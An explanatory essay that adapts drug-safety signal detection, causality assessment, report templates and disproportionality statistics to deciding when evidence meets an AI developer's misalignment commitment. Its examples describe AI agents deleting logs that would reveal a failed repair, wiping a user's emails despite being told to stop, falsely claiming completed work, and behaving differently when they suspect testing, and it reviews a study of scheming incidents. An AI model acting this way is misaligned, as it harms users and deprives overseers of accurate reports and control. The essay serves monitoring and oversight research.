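# Drug Safety Signal Detection and Causality Assessment as a Model for Misalignment Triggers

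## How drug safety monitoring works and what an AI safety commitment must decide

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, mostly after regulators have approved them. Doctors, patients and drug companies report cases of suspected harm. Regulators, such as the European Medicines Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), search the reports for patterns, investigate the ones that look real, and decide whether to change a drug's label, restrict its use or withdraw it. A single report rarely proves that a drug caused harm, because a patient who fell ill after taking it may have done so for unrelated reasons.

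Some AI developers now face a similar problem. They have promised to take steps such as adding safeguards or holding back a release if their systems turn out to be dangerous. Some of these promises also cover misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. Evidence of misalignment tends to arrive in pieces, such as a user's complaint, an engineer's log or a transcript posted online, and someone has to decide whether those pieces meet the condition in the promise.

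### Why monitoring continues after approval

Before approval, a company tests its drug in clinical trials, typically on a few thousand people over months or a few years. That is enough to show whether the drug works and to reveal its common side effects, but not to reliably detect rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one in 10,000 patients. In a programme of 3,000 patients, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the company would need roughly 30,000 patients. Under the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n (at 95% confidence) if none of n patients has a case. A single case would be weak evidence against the drug, because liver failure also occurs in people who take no drug. Trial patients are also unrepresentative, because companies generally exclude pregnant women and often exclude the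 very old and people on several other medicines. And a trial that ends after a year cannot reveal a harm that takes five years to develop.

The thalidomide disaster made these gaps obvious. The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. In 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz and the Australian obstetrician William McBride separately linked it to severe limb defects in newborns, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that November. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 children, according to the usual estimate. Doctors had been seeing individual cases for some time, but no office collected their observations. Britain set up its Yellow Card reporting scheme in 1964, and the World Health Organization began an international programme in 1968. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and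 colleagues, 2025) recounts that the US Congress began requiring evidence of safety before sale in 1938, after Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. In 1962 Congress also required companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA.

The rule of three also applies to AI models. If a developer runs 10,000 test sessions before release and sees no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 acts of sabotage a day across ten million daily sessions. Even this bound assumes that the test sessions resemble real ones. Unlike drugs, AI models sometimes recognise test conditions and may behave differently under them.

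### From event to signal

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence in a patient who has taken a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The event counts as an adverse reaction only if there is at least a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. A spontaneous report is an unsolicited message from a clinician or consumer to a company, regulator or other organisation that describes a suspected adverse reaction and does not come from a study.

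The European Medicines Agency treats every spontaneous report as a suspected adverse reaction, even if the reporter gives no opinion about the cause, because it assumes that people who report an event suspect the drug. The only exceptions are reports whose reporter expressly rules the drug out or believes the event is unrelated to it. When a company later reviews all its cases together, it must not reject one merely because the original reporter thought the drug was not to blame, according to the agency's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026).

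The nearest AI equivalent is a misbehavior report, a record from any source of an AI system acting against instructions or intentions, made before anyone knows the cause. This category is broader than spontaneous reports because it includes what the developer's own monitoring finds. Drug regulators keep spontaneous reports separate from cases found by monitoring. The European Medicines Agency's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026) treats a company's monitoring and analysis of social media posts about its drug as organised data collection, so cases found this way are not spontaneous. A developer that searches its own logs for misconduct is doing much the same thing, and it should not add what it finds to its count of unprompted user complaints.

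Regulators take an interest in reports that amount to a signal. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a signal as information from one or more sources that suggests "a new potentially causal association, or a new aspect of a known association" between a treatment and an event, and that someone judges likely enough "to justify verificatory action". The wording comes from a 2012 EU regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), most of which has applied since February 2026, changed several related procedures but kept the core of the definition. The definition has three parts.

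To count as a signal, the link between a drug and a reaction has to be new. If the package leaflet already lists headache, another headache is not a signal. A known reaction can qualify again when its frequency, severity, duration or outcome changes, or when it starts to appear in a different group of patients. An AI developer can apply this rule only if it keeps a written record of what its models are known to do. If a model's release documents record that it sometimes claims to have run tests it never ran, one more such claim is not new, but a tenfold increase would be, and so would the first case in which the false claim covered up damage. Before a reaction goes on a drug's label, a regulator has normally weighed it against the drug's benefits. A developer may have listed a behaviour without any comparable review, so a known behaviour should not be assumed to be an accepted one.

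The link must also be possibly causal, which is a weak requirement. The European Medicines Agency warns on its *Signal management* page that a signal does not directly mean that the medicine caused the event, since an illness or another medicine could be responsible. For an AI system, other possible causes include the user's instructions, a fault in the surrounding software and tampering by an outsider.

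Finally, the link has to be likely enough to justify checking. This is a judgment about how to spend investigators' time, and it requires much less than showing that the link is probably real. It seems reasonable to set the threshold lower for more serious harms. A 5% chance that a drug destroys the liver is worth investigating, but a 5% chance that it causes a dry mouth perhaps is not. This gives regulators one threshold for investigating a problem and a separate, higher one for acting on it. If a developer's promise contains only one threshold, a low one would force expensive action on thin evidence, and a high one would leave early warnings without any consequence.

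### The steps from report to action

European regulators take a suspicion through a fixed sequence, and other systems follow broadly similar ones.

1. Collection: clinicians, patients and companies send in reports, which regulators store in a shared database (EudraVigilance in the EU).
2. Detection: reviewers look for possible signals by reading cases, by running statistics over the database, or both.
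3. Validation: a reviewer checks whether the documents behind a signal hold enough evidence of a new, possibly causal link to justify further analysis.
4. Confirmation: within 30 days of receiving a validated signal, a designated authority decides whether it needs analysis at EU level.
5. Assessment: the agency's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee weighs all the available evidence on whether the drug causes the event.
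6. Action: the committee recommends a response, which can be anything from no action through further study or a new warning to urgent restrictions on use.

The term "confirmed signal" is easy to misread. It sounds like an established harm, but confirmation comes before assessment, and the European Medicines Agency says that it does not imply a causal relationship. An AI developer that announced a "confirmed signal of misalignment" would alarm people for no good reason or, if it had promised to act on confirmed misalignment, start an argument about whether it now had to.

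The European Medicines Agency's documents differ on what it means for a signal to be "refuted". In the 2017 module, a signal is refuted when reviewers cannot establish a causal link at that point in time. In its 2026 note, the agency bases refutation on evidence against a link, and tells companies to keep an inconclusive signal open and return to it in the next periodic report or another procedure. A signal with a few suggestive cases and no decisive evidence either way could therefore be closed on a literal reading of the 2017 module, but would stay open under the 2026 note. For drugs the difference may be small in practice, since more reports will come in regardless. For an AI developer deciding whether it must hold back a product, the treatment of inconclusive evidence could determine the decision, and the 2026 version looks like the better one to copy.

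### Conditional commitments and their triggers

A conditional commitment, often called an if-then commitment in AI policy, is a developer's promise to take a stated action if a stated condition, the trigger, is met. Commitments vary by developer and keep changing, but the early ones mostly concerned capability. Typically, a developer would promise not to release a model without specified safeguards if the model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon.

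For a trigger of this kind, the developer can write or commission a test, run it on the model and compare the score with a number chosen beforehand. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, describes such thresholds as simple decision rules but cautions that they are imperfect proxies, which favour whatever can be measured. People still dispute capability scores, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do, or the test may be a poor stand-in for the real task. But they can at least rerun the test under agreed conditions.

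Misalignment is harder to score than capability. Getting a system to use a capability once is enough to show that it has it, whereas misalignment concerns what a system does, and what it is aiming at, when nobody is steering it towards a particular answer. Developers do test for misalignment and could define their trigger as a failing score, but this approach has the same weakness as pre-approval drug trials, because a system that passes may still misbehave at a low rate. A commitment that depended on the test alone would place no obligation on a developer whose system passed and then misbehaved in a customer's network.

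So some of the evidence has to come from use, and that evidence is unreliable. Five reports may describe one incident, or a user may have asked the model to play a villain and left that out of the complaint. Logs go missing, nobody knows how many sessions went well, and a newspaper story can double the number of reports in a week with no change in the system's behaviour. If the developer decides how to interpret the reports only after they arrive, with a release at stake, it will usually be able to find an innocent explanation for each one, and a hostile critic could as easily blame the system. A rule written in advance constrains both. It would have to specify which reports count, what rate to compare them with, who makes the judgement, how long that person has, and what happens if the evidence stays inconclusive. The rule can still leave room for judgement. The European Medicines Agency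 tells companies and regulators to use clinical judgement at all times in detecting signals, whether or not they use statistical methods.

### Case causality, general causation and a third question

Case causality is whether a suspected cause produced a particular harm in a particular patient. General causation is whether it can produce harms of that kind at all. Thalidomide, for example, is known to be able to cause limb defects in a developing child, but rare inherited conditions cause similar defects. General causation therefore does not establish that the drug harmed a given child, even one whose mother took it.

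A single case can also support a general conclusion. If thalidomide certainly caused one child's injury, then it can cause such injuries, which is why regulators care so much about good individual cases. Signal assessment is about general causation. The European Medicines Agency asks companies to review all their accumulated data and weigh the evidence for and against a causal link. But many of the facts in that review come from single patients, such as how soon the event followed the first dose, whether it went away when the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge) and whether it came back when the patient took it again (rechallenge). Reviewers have standard scales for judging single cases.

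Suppose a user asks an AI coding agent, which writes and runs software on the user's behalf, to repair a failing program. Afterwards, the log file that recorded the failures is gone. The case question is whether the agent's model caused this deletion. A clean-up script may have deleted the file overnight, or an attacker may have planted an instruction to delete it in a web page that the agent read. The general question is whether this model ever deletes records without being asked to on similar tasks.

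Even if the answer to both is yes, applying a misalignment commitment still requires answering a third question, whether the act came from a misaligned aim or an ordinary fault. This question has no real counterpart in drug safety because a drug has no aims. If a drug damages livers, its label needs a warning whatever the chemical pathway, and the mechanism matters mainly as evidence that the link is plausible. The model that deleted the log may have mistaken it for a temporary file, got the folder wrong, or removed it because it showed that the model's repair had not worked. The deletion may look identical in the record under all three explanations, but only the last would meet a condition that refers to misalignment. The user has lost the file in any case, and the developer may well want to fix the problem before it knows which explanation is right.

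The wording of a promise determines which of these questions someone has to answer. "If one of our systems deliberately undermines oversight" depends on a single case, including the system's aim. "If our models show a tendency to undermine oversight" depends on pooled evidence, and a developer could meet that condition without being sure about any one incident. A promise that mentions only "evidence of misalignment" leaves the choice between them open until someone has to decide whether the condition has been met.

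### Proposals to copy adverse event reporting for AI

The idea of borrowing from drug safety is a few years old. Gailmard and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Guha and colleagues that discussed mandatory disclosure of adverse events, and a recommendation from the same year by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a US government advisory body. They propose a reporting system run by or with government, with mandatory reports for a narrow class of severe events (including "emergent malicious behavior") and voluntary reports for lesser harms. Bommasani and colleagues recommend much the same for California, with narrow criteria at first, regular revision, and mandatory reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups, since the two documents share several authors and some of the California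 authors also worked on the advisory committee's recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues' four principles for such a system cover which agencies see the reports, which events qualify, who must report, and what existing law can do about the harms, but they don't include a method for working out what caused an event.

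## Collecting reports that can be counted and compared

Reports of liver failure must be in a form that can be counted before anyone can judge whether a drug has too many of them. European regulators therefore require a few basic facts in every case, record each event in a shared vocabulary, and search the database for duplicate cases. Developers and researchers have only begun to do this for AI misbehavior reports, and the largest attempt so far shows how much the final count depends on the choices made in producing it.

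### What a drug report must contain

Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI* (2017), a case report is valid if it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, at least one suspected drug and at least one suspected adverse reaction. An age, a sex or a set of initials is enough to identify the patient. These requirements establish that a particular person had a particular event, so that a reviewer can ask for more details and recognise the case if it is reported again by another route. "Several of my patients fainted on this drug" is not a valid report, because the number of patients is unknown. A company that receives such a message still has to record it and try to get the missing information.

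Once a case is valid, the company must send it to EudraVigilance within 15 days if it is serious and within 90 days if it is not. These deadlines apply whether or not the company believes that its drug was to blame. An event is serious if it caused death, threatened the patient's life, led to or prolonged a hospital stay, caused lasting disability or a birth defect, or was otherwise medically important. A severe headache is usually not serious in this sense. For measuring compliance, the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) treats the day the sender received its latest information as day 0. In 2025, companies met the deadlines for 80% to 97% of their reports, depending on the deadline, and national regulators for 71% to 86%.

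### Naming the event

People describe the same event in different words, and a computer that counts "felt queasy" separately from "nausea" will undercount the event. Regulators solve this with MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which arranges medical terms in five levels. "Feeling queasy" is a lowest level term. It belongs to the preferred term "nausea", which sits under the high level term "nausea and vomiting symptoms", the high level group term "gastrointestinal signs and symptoms" and, at the top, the system organ class "gastrointestinal disorders". There are 27 system organ classes and more than 25,000 preferred terms.

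The level at which reviewers count reports affects what they find. Suppose a new drug has twelve reports of liver damage, three each coded as "hepatic failure", "hepatitis", "jaundice" and "hepatic enzyme increased". A reviewer who checks one preferred term at a time sees only three reports under each, too few to stand out. Counting the whole class "hepatobiliary disorders" brings nine of the reports together, but it also includes gallstones and other problems unrelated to the drug, which can hide the excess. It still misses the three enzyme reports, because MedDRA puts laboratory results in a separate class called "investigations". Screening usually works on preferred terms. For known problem areas, reviewers also use Standardised MedDRA Queries, which are predefined groups of terms that experts have judged relevant to one condition.

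Coders also follow a rule that would be useful for AI. They choose the term for what the reporter described and do not add a diagnosis. If a doctor reports chest pain and breathlessness, the coder enters those two symptoms, even if a heart attack seems the obvious explanation. A coder who entered "myocardial infarction" would be making a diagnosis, and later reviewers could not see that anyone had made that judgment. The AI equivalent is to enter "deleted a log file without being asked" rather than "covered its tracks".

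### Removing duplicates

At the end of 2025 EudraVigilance held 31.3 million reports about 17.9 million cases. Most of the difference is harmless, because a case consists of an initial report plus any follow-ups, and the database links them. Separate cases that describe the same patient are a problem, for example when a doctor writes to the national regulator and the patient writes to the company. If a drug has five reports of a rare reaction, two duplicates are enough to create a false impression.

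In 2025 the European Medicines Agency assessed 202,820 pairs of suspected duplicates and generated 106,666 master reports, each combining the information from cases judged to be the same. In 2024 it assessed slightly more pairs but generated 52,661 master reports. The agency attributes part of the increase to a change in how its algorithm weights evidence and part to clearing a backlog of small clusters in Canadian data, so the number of duplicates arriving did not necessarily double.

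Two reports that agree on a detail are more likely to be duplicates if unrelated reports would seldom agree on it, so rarer matches get more weight. In simplified form, a match adds log₂(1/p) to the score, where p is the chance that two unrelated cases would match on that detail. Two unrelated patients have the same sex about half the time, so that match adds 1. They have the same date of birth perhaps once in 25,000 times, so that match adds nearly 15. The World Health Organization's database uses a fuller version of this method, called vigiMatch, which also subtracts points for mismatches. For AI reports, the name of a popular model is as weak a clue as the patient's sex, whereas an unusual file path or error message would be nearly as strong a clue as a date of birth.

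### How many reactions nobody reports

Most adverse reactions never reach a regulator. The most cited estimate comes from *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study found reactions by a more thorough method, such as following patients closely, and the review calculated what percentage of them were missing from the spontaneous reporting system. The median was 94%, with an interquartile range of 82% to 98%. Even in the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

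A single multiplier, such as 17 for a 94% shortfall, can't reliably correct every count, because the multiplier would be about 6 at an 82% shortfall and 50 at 98%. The studies also used very different methods, and nearly all of them predate the EU's current system. The review supports the view that nobody can infer a drug's risk from its number of reports, and that a small number of reports is poor evidence of safety. Few complaints about a model should likewise be poor evidence that it is safe, particularly if the developer's staff know that a complaint might delay a release.

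### Where AI misbehavior reports come from

No single body collects reports of AI misbehavior the way regulators collect drug safety reports. The AI reports are scattered across several places, each with different gaps.

The AI Incident Database is a public, volunteer-supported project that records alleged harms and near-harms involving AI systems and accepts submissions from anyone. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incident numbers from May through July 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards and builds its entries from news articles. A database built this way misses incidents that journalists rarely cover, such as a coding agent deleting someone's files. It can also combine many incidents into one entry, so counting entries can undercount incidents. For example,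 *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single OECD entry, with an AI-generated summary, that describes a research group's finding of more than 300 incidents in July.

*Social media.* Users post screenshots within minutes, and AI developers cannot edit the posts. But Eastern Eye (2026), reporting on the same research group, notes that an incident is counted only if someone notices it, recognises it as significant and makes it public, and that software developers posted most of this year's cases. A hospital clerk whose AI assistant invented a record is less likely than a software developer to know that anything went wrong, and less free to post about it.

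Developers' own logs are the only source that can supply exposure, because developers hold the full transcripts and know how many sessions took place. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers typically run fast automated classifiers on live traffic and slower ones on stored conversations. These classifiers find the kinds of misconduct they were trained to find. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That study covered production incidents in general, so the share for misbehavior could be quite different. Logs also cover only the developer's own systems, so a developer may see its model issue a delete command and never learn that the customer had no backup. Developers have no logs of openly released models that people run on their own machines.

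Mandatory reports go to governments, so they reach someone other than the developer. They cover few kinds of event, as the next subsection shows.

Combining the sources would be easier if they shared a standard terminology like MedDRA. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Some schemes sort incidents by cause and others by harm, which is defensible because these are different questions. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that a scheme based on technologies and designed before the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, would now put most incidents under "other". MedDRA's maintainers deal with the same problem by releasing a new version twice a year.

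Researchers increasingly use language models to code reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compares the tracker's automated ratings with an expert consensus. It also lists known weaknesses of such ratings, including invented details and scores that bunch in a narrow range. Bunching is a particular problem when counting cases above a cut-off, because a small shift in how the model scores can move many cases across it.

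### Legal duties to report AI incidents

| Law | Events that require a report | Deadline | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
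| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, as above | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Duty applies since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, as in California | 72 hours, as announced at signing | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

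The best-known European deadlines, in Article 73 of the AI Act, bind providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The developers most likely to have made misalignment commitments fall under a separate article on the most capable general-purpose models, which requires them to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying out its own weights), 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

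California's definition of a critical safety incident has four branches. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and two cover death or bodily injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control. The fourth is the closest provision in the table to a legal duty to report misalignment. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and it requires no injury. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. That last condition leaves much to the developer's judgment. A model that altered one monitoring log in one customer's account might meet every other condition but not this one.

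New York originally tied its definition to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, but the amended act uses California's wording, as Sidhu and colleagues note. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) gives the effective date. When the governor's office announced the signing in December 2025, it said that the 72 hours would run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. That wording could weaken the deadline, because a developer can take as long as it likes to make that determination. A drug company's 15 days, by contrast, begin when it receives four basic facts.

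These laws would miss most of the events that could show misalignment early. The coding agent that deleted a log file in the earlier example injured nobody, damaged no infrastructure and raised no demonstrable catastrophic risk. European drug companies must also report non-serious reactions, with a longer deadline, but the laws in the table have no equivalent requirement. California's emergency office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027, so outside researchers won't be able to use its individual cases. A developer that wants reports of less serious events to inform a commitment has to collect them itself or rely on someone who collects them publicly.

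### An attempt to count incidents from public posts

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) is the closest thing to a drug-style case series for AI. The researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the study. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but it covers "scheming-related" incidents, a wider category that also includes misaligned conduct without concealment and concealment on its own.

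The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a term for misconduct or an expression of alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep a post when in doubt, discarded the clearly irrelevant ones and left 183,420. The researchers call these incident reports and state that many may not be credible.

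A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. A post with no transcript or screenshot was supposed to score 0, however dramatic the claim. A 1 meant an obvious mistake, a misunderstanding or a jailbreak (a user's attempt to defeat the model's safeguards). A 3 meant the behaviour was ambiguous and an innocent explanation was at least as plausible as scheming. The cut-off was 5, which required clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation that was more plausible than an innocent one. A 7 required evidence strong enough to concern a sceptical expert. The prompt also instructed the model to choose the lower score when unsure between two, and to assume an ordinary error if in doubt. Of the 183,420 posts, 895 scored 5 or more.

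After duplicates were removed, 516 of the 698 incidents had a score of exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion, while 152 had a 6 and 30 scored higher. With a cut-off of 6, the study would have reported 182 incidents. The score also combines factors that drug reviewers assess separately, since a post could get a 5 because its evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor, or the poster was not fully credible. The researchers also scored harm separately, but the headline count doesn't use that score.

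The researchers reduced 895 posts to 698 incidents in three stages. They first grouped posts whose summaries used similar words, which left 809 clusters. They then merged clusters that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording was at least slightly similar, leaving 690. Finally, they inspected every cluster of three or more posts and corrected mistakes, which raised the total to 698. The paper describes this last stage as manual, although its software list names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

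Much of the duplication came from one event, in which an agent bulk-deleted a user's emails while she told it to stop. This event was the subject of 112 of the 895 posts, so without deduplication it would have made up an eighth of the total.

The corrections show that reports can be wrongly merged when the matching details are too common. The second stage had merged six unrelated accidents in which Claude deleted someone's data, because "Claude" and "deleted data" matched. The last stage correctly separated them, but it also split five posts about Replit, a coding platform, into five incidents. By the paper's descriptions, two of those posts were a later report of a database deletion and a follow-up to a codebase wipe, events already covered in the group, and a third was a round-up of several companies' accidents. The database deletion had also been in the news in July 2025, three months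 before the study period began. A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but they could greatly change the count for a single product with five reports.

To test the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of posts to which one rater gave score i and the other score j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them independently of the other. A three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two humans reached 0.70. The researchers ran nine language models three times each, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.77 against the human consensus.

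These figures do not show that the model rates better than people do, because the 0.70 compares two individuals, while the 0.77 compares the model with the average of both, which is a steadier target. The researchers also chose the best of nine models using the same 52 posts on which they reported its performance, which tends to inflate the winner's score. Agreement about a post is not evidence that scheming took place, since two people can misread the same screenshot in the same way.

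The test's small size is a bigger problem. If the model wrongly gave a 5 or more to 0.2% of the 183,420 screened posts, that would produce about 370 false reports, or two-fifths of the 895. A test on 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate that low. Even if the model made no errors on those posts, the true rate could be nearly 6% by the rule of three. A better check would be to have people investigate a random sample of the 895, contacting the posters where possible. The researchers did look into the background of some incidents, and they mention that further work might need to contact posters.

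The researchers acknowledge several other limits. Screenshots can be faked, although links to shared chats are harder to forge. The study covers one platform with an unusual population. It has no figure for exposure, so the 4.9-fold rise in monthly incidents between the first and last months does not by itself show that models were behaving worse. The more severe harms were the hardest to attribute to scheming, because misread instructions or poor judgment could explain them equally well. The researchers found no cases of a model deliberately underperforming on tests or pretending to be aligned during training, as one would expect from posts about everyday use.

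Later uses of the project's data have been less careful with the name. The study's own chart labels the 698 cases "misalignment incidents", and the OECD entry describes the project's more recent cases as loss-of-control incidents. Someone who learned only that there had been 300 losses of control in July could easily think that a trigger had been met. The method finds posts with credible-looking evidence of conduct that might matter, which is roughly what a drug regulator has after collecting spontaneous reports. The study is an advance in collecting such reports, and it gives enough detail for others to repeat it.

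### A template for AI misbehavior reports

The four criteria for a valid drug report carry over with little change. A valid misbehavior report could require an identifiable source, an identifiable session (in place of the patient), a named model and a described act. These are enough to count the report and request more information. The table fills in the remaining fields for the coding agent and missing log example.

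| Field | Example entry | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and report number | Case 417, report 2 | Separating follow-ups from new cases |
| Source | Customer's engineer, unprompted, through the support form | Keeping complaints apart from what monitoring finds; asking questions |
| Dates | Act on 3 March, received on 9 March | Matching duplicates; spotting a rise that follows publicity; starting the clock |
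| Model version | Exact build identifier and settings | Comparing models; reproducing the act |
| System prompt | Full text of the operator's standing instructions | Checking whether the operator asked for the act |
| Tools and permissions | Could run commands and delete files; a nightly clean-up script had the same access | Establishing whether the model could have done it, and what else could |
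| User's instructions | Repair the failing program; nothing about logs | Deciding whether the act went against a request |
| Transcript | Complete, with timed tool calls; visible reasoning is a summary | Reconstructing the order of events; weighing evidence of aim |
| Outcome | Log lost, no backup, program reported as repaired | Judging seriousness |
| Real use or test | Real use | Keeping elicited behaviour out of the count |
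| Behaviour code | Deleted a file without being asked | Counting like with like |
| Reruns | Deletion in 2 of 50 attempts under the same conditions | The nearest equivalent of rechallenge |
| Exposure | 40,000 sessions that month with this version and these tools | Turning a count into a rate |

The developer has to supply the last two entries. It may also have to supply the exact model version, because a company can update a model without changing the product name, and a customer who reports "the coding assistant" may not know which version was running. Pooling reports on two versions could hide a fault that only one of them has.

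The system prompt matters because it can change the meaning of everything after it. In the highest-scoring incident in *Scheming in the wild*, an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Outsiders could not check whether the agent's owner had asked for the attack until he published the agent's instructions, which an ordinary screenshot would not have shown.

In long sessions, the software may compress earlier messages to save space, so the model can lose an instruction that a reader still sees in the transcript. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report one case in which a model claimed to have saved files to disk, and the loss was discovered after such a compression. The record should therefore keep what the model had in front of it at the time, as well as what the user saw. Some products also show a second model's summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning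 itself, so reviewers looking for evidence of the model's aim have to know which one they are reading.

Besides recording whether the session was real use or a test, a report should have a second entry for any sign in the transcript that the model mistook real use for a test. The same study found models in ordinary use that made this mistake and adjusted their answers. Without the second entry, a developer could treat behaviour as typical of everyday use when the model produced it because it thought it was being tested.

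Transcripts also contain customers' code and private messages, and people will report less if they expect these to circulate. The European Medicines Agency faced the same problem with patient data and published rules in 2025 on which personal details senders must mask. An AI developer could mask names and credentials on receipt and keep the original under restricted access, since reviewers usually need to know the order of commands more than whose files they were. The form should also record whether a field is empty because nobody asked, the reporter did not know or the log no longer exists. For missing logs, it should distinguish those the agent deleted from those that expired, for example after 30 days.

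## Testing whether a drug and an event are reported together too often

Even after coding and deduplication, the database is far too large for reviewers to read. The World Health Organization's database received more than 2.7 million new reports in 2019, according to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*. Regulators therefore make the first pass by computer, using disproportionality analysis, which tests whether an event makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. A drug-event pair that crosses a preset threshold is called a signal of disproportionate reporting. Despite the name, a person still has to read the cases before anyone can call the pair a signal.

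### The two-by-two table

Regulators can rarely use spontaneous reports to compare the proportion of each drug's users who were injured, because they don't know the exposure (how many people took the drug) and most injuries go unreported. Disproportionality analysis uses the drug's other reports as the denominator instead of the number of users. Suppose a database of 500,000 cases includes 1,000 for an invented Drug A, and 20 of these mention liver failure. The comparator is all the other drugs combined.

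| | Liver failure | No liver failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 498,000 | 499,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of the comparator's reports:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (20/1,000) / (1,000/499,000) ≈ 10.0

Liver failure accounts for 2% of Drug A's reports and 0.2% of all other reports. If Drug A were typical, about 2 of its reports would mention liver failure instead of 20. This comparison assumes that the other reports cover a diverse mix of drugs, most of which do not cause the event, so that their share reflects how often the event happens to patients on any medicine. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) states this assumption in its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017).

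The PRR compares shares of reports, so a PRR of 10 does not mean that Drug A makes liver failure ten times as likely. A drug's shares must add up to 100%, so the PRR for one event also depends on how often the drug's other effects are reported. If Drug A also caused widespread nausea, leading to another 1,000 reports, the same 20 reports of liver failure would be spread over 2,000 reports instead of 1,000, and the PRR would halve.

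### The odds ratio and its margin of error

EMA uses the reporting odds ratio (ROR), which divides odds instead of shares. Candore, Monzon and colleagues, in *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*, give the agency's formula:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (20/980) / (1,000/498,000) ≈ 10.2

When an event is rare, b is almost the same as a + b, so the ROR and the PRR are nearly equal. The ROR has a simple confidence interval, which gives the range of values that are reasonably compatible with the counts:

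Standard error = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) ≈ 0.228

95% interval = e^(ln ROR ± 1.96 × standard error) ≈ 6.5 to 15.9

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20 reports of liver failure on Drug A, since 1/20 is about fifty times 1/980 or 1/1,000. More reports about other drugs would barely narrow the interval.

Drug B has only 100 reports, one of them for liver failure. Against the same comparator, its ROR is about 5, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 36. An unrelated drug would have an ROR of 1, which falls within that interval, so the data are compatible with no association. Regulators therefore usually apply their thresholds to the lower end of the interval. EMA prefers the lower bound because it falls further below the estimate when there are few reports, so it reflects both the size of the excess and the amount of evidence.

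### Pulling small counts toward no effect

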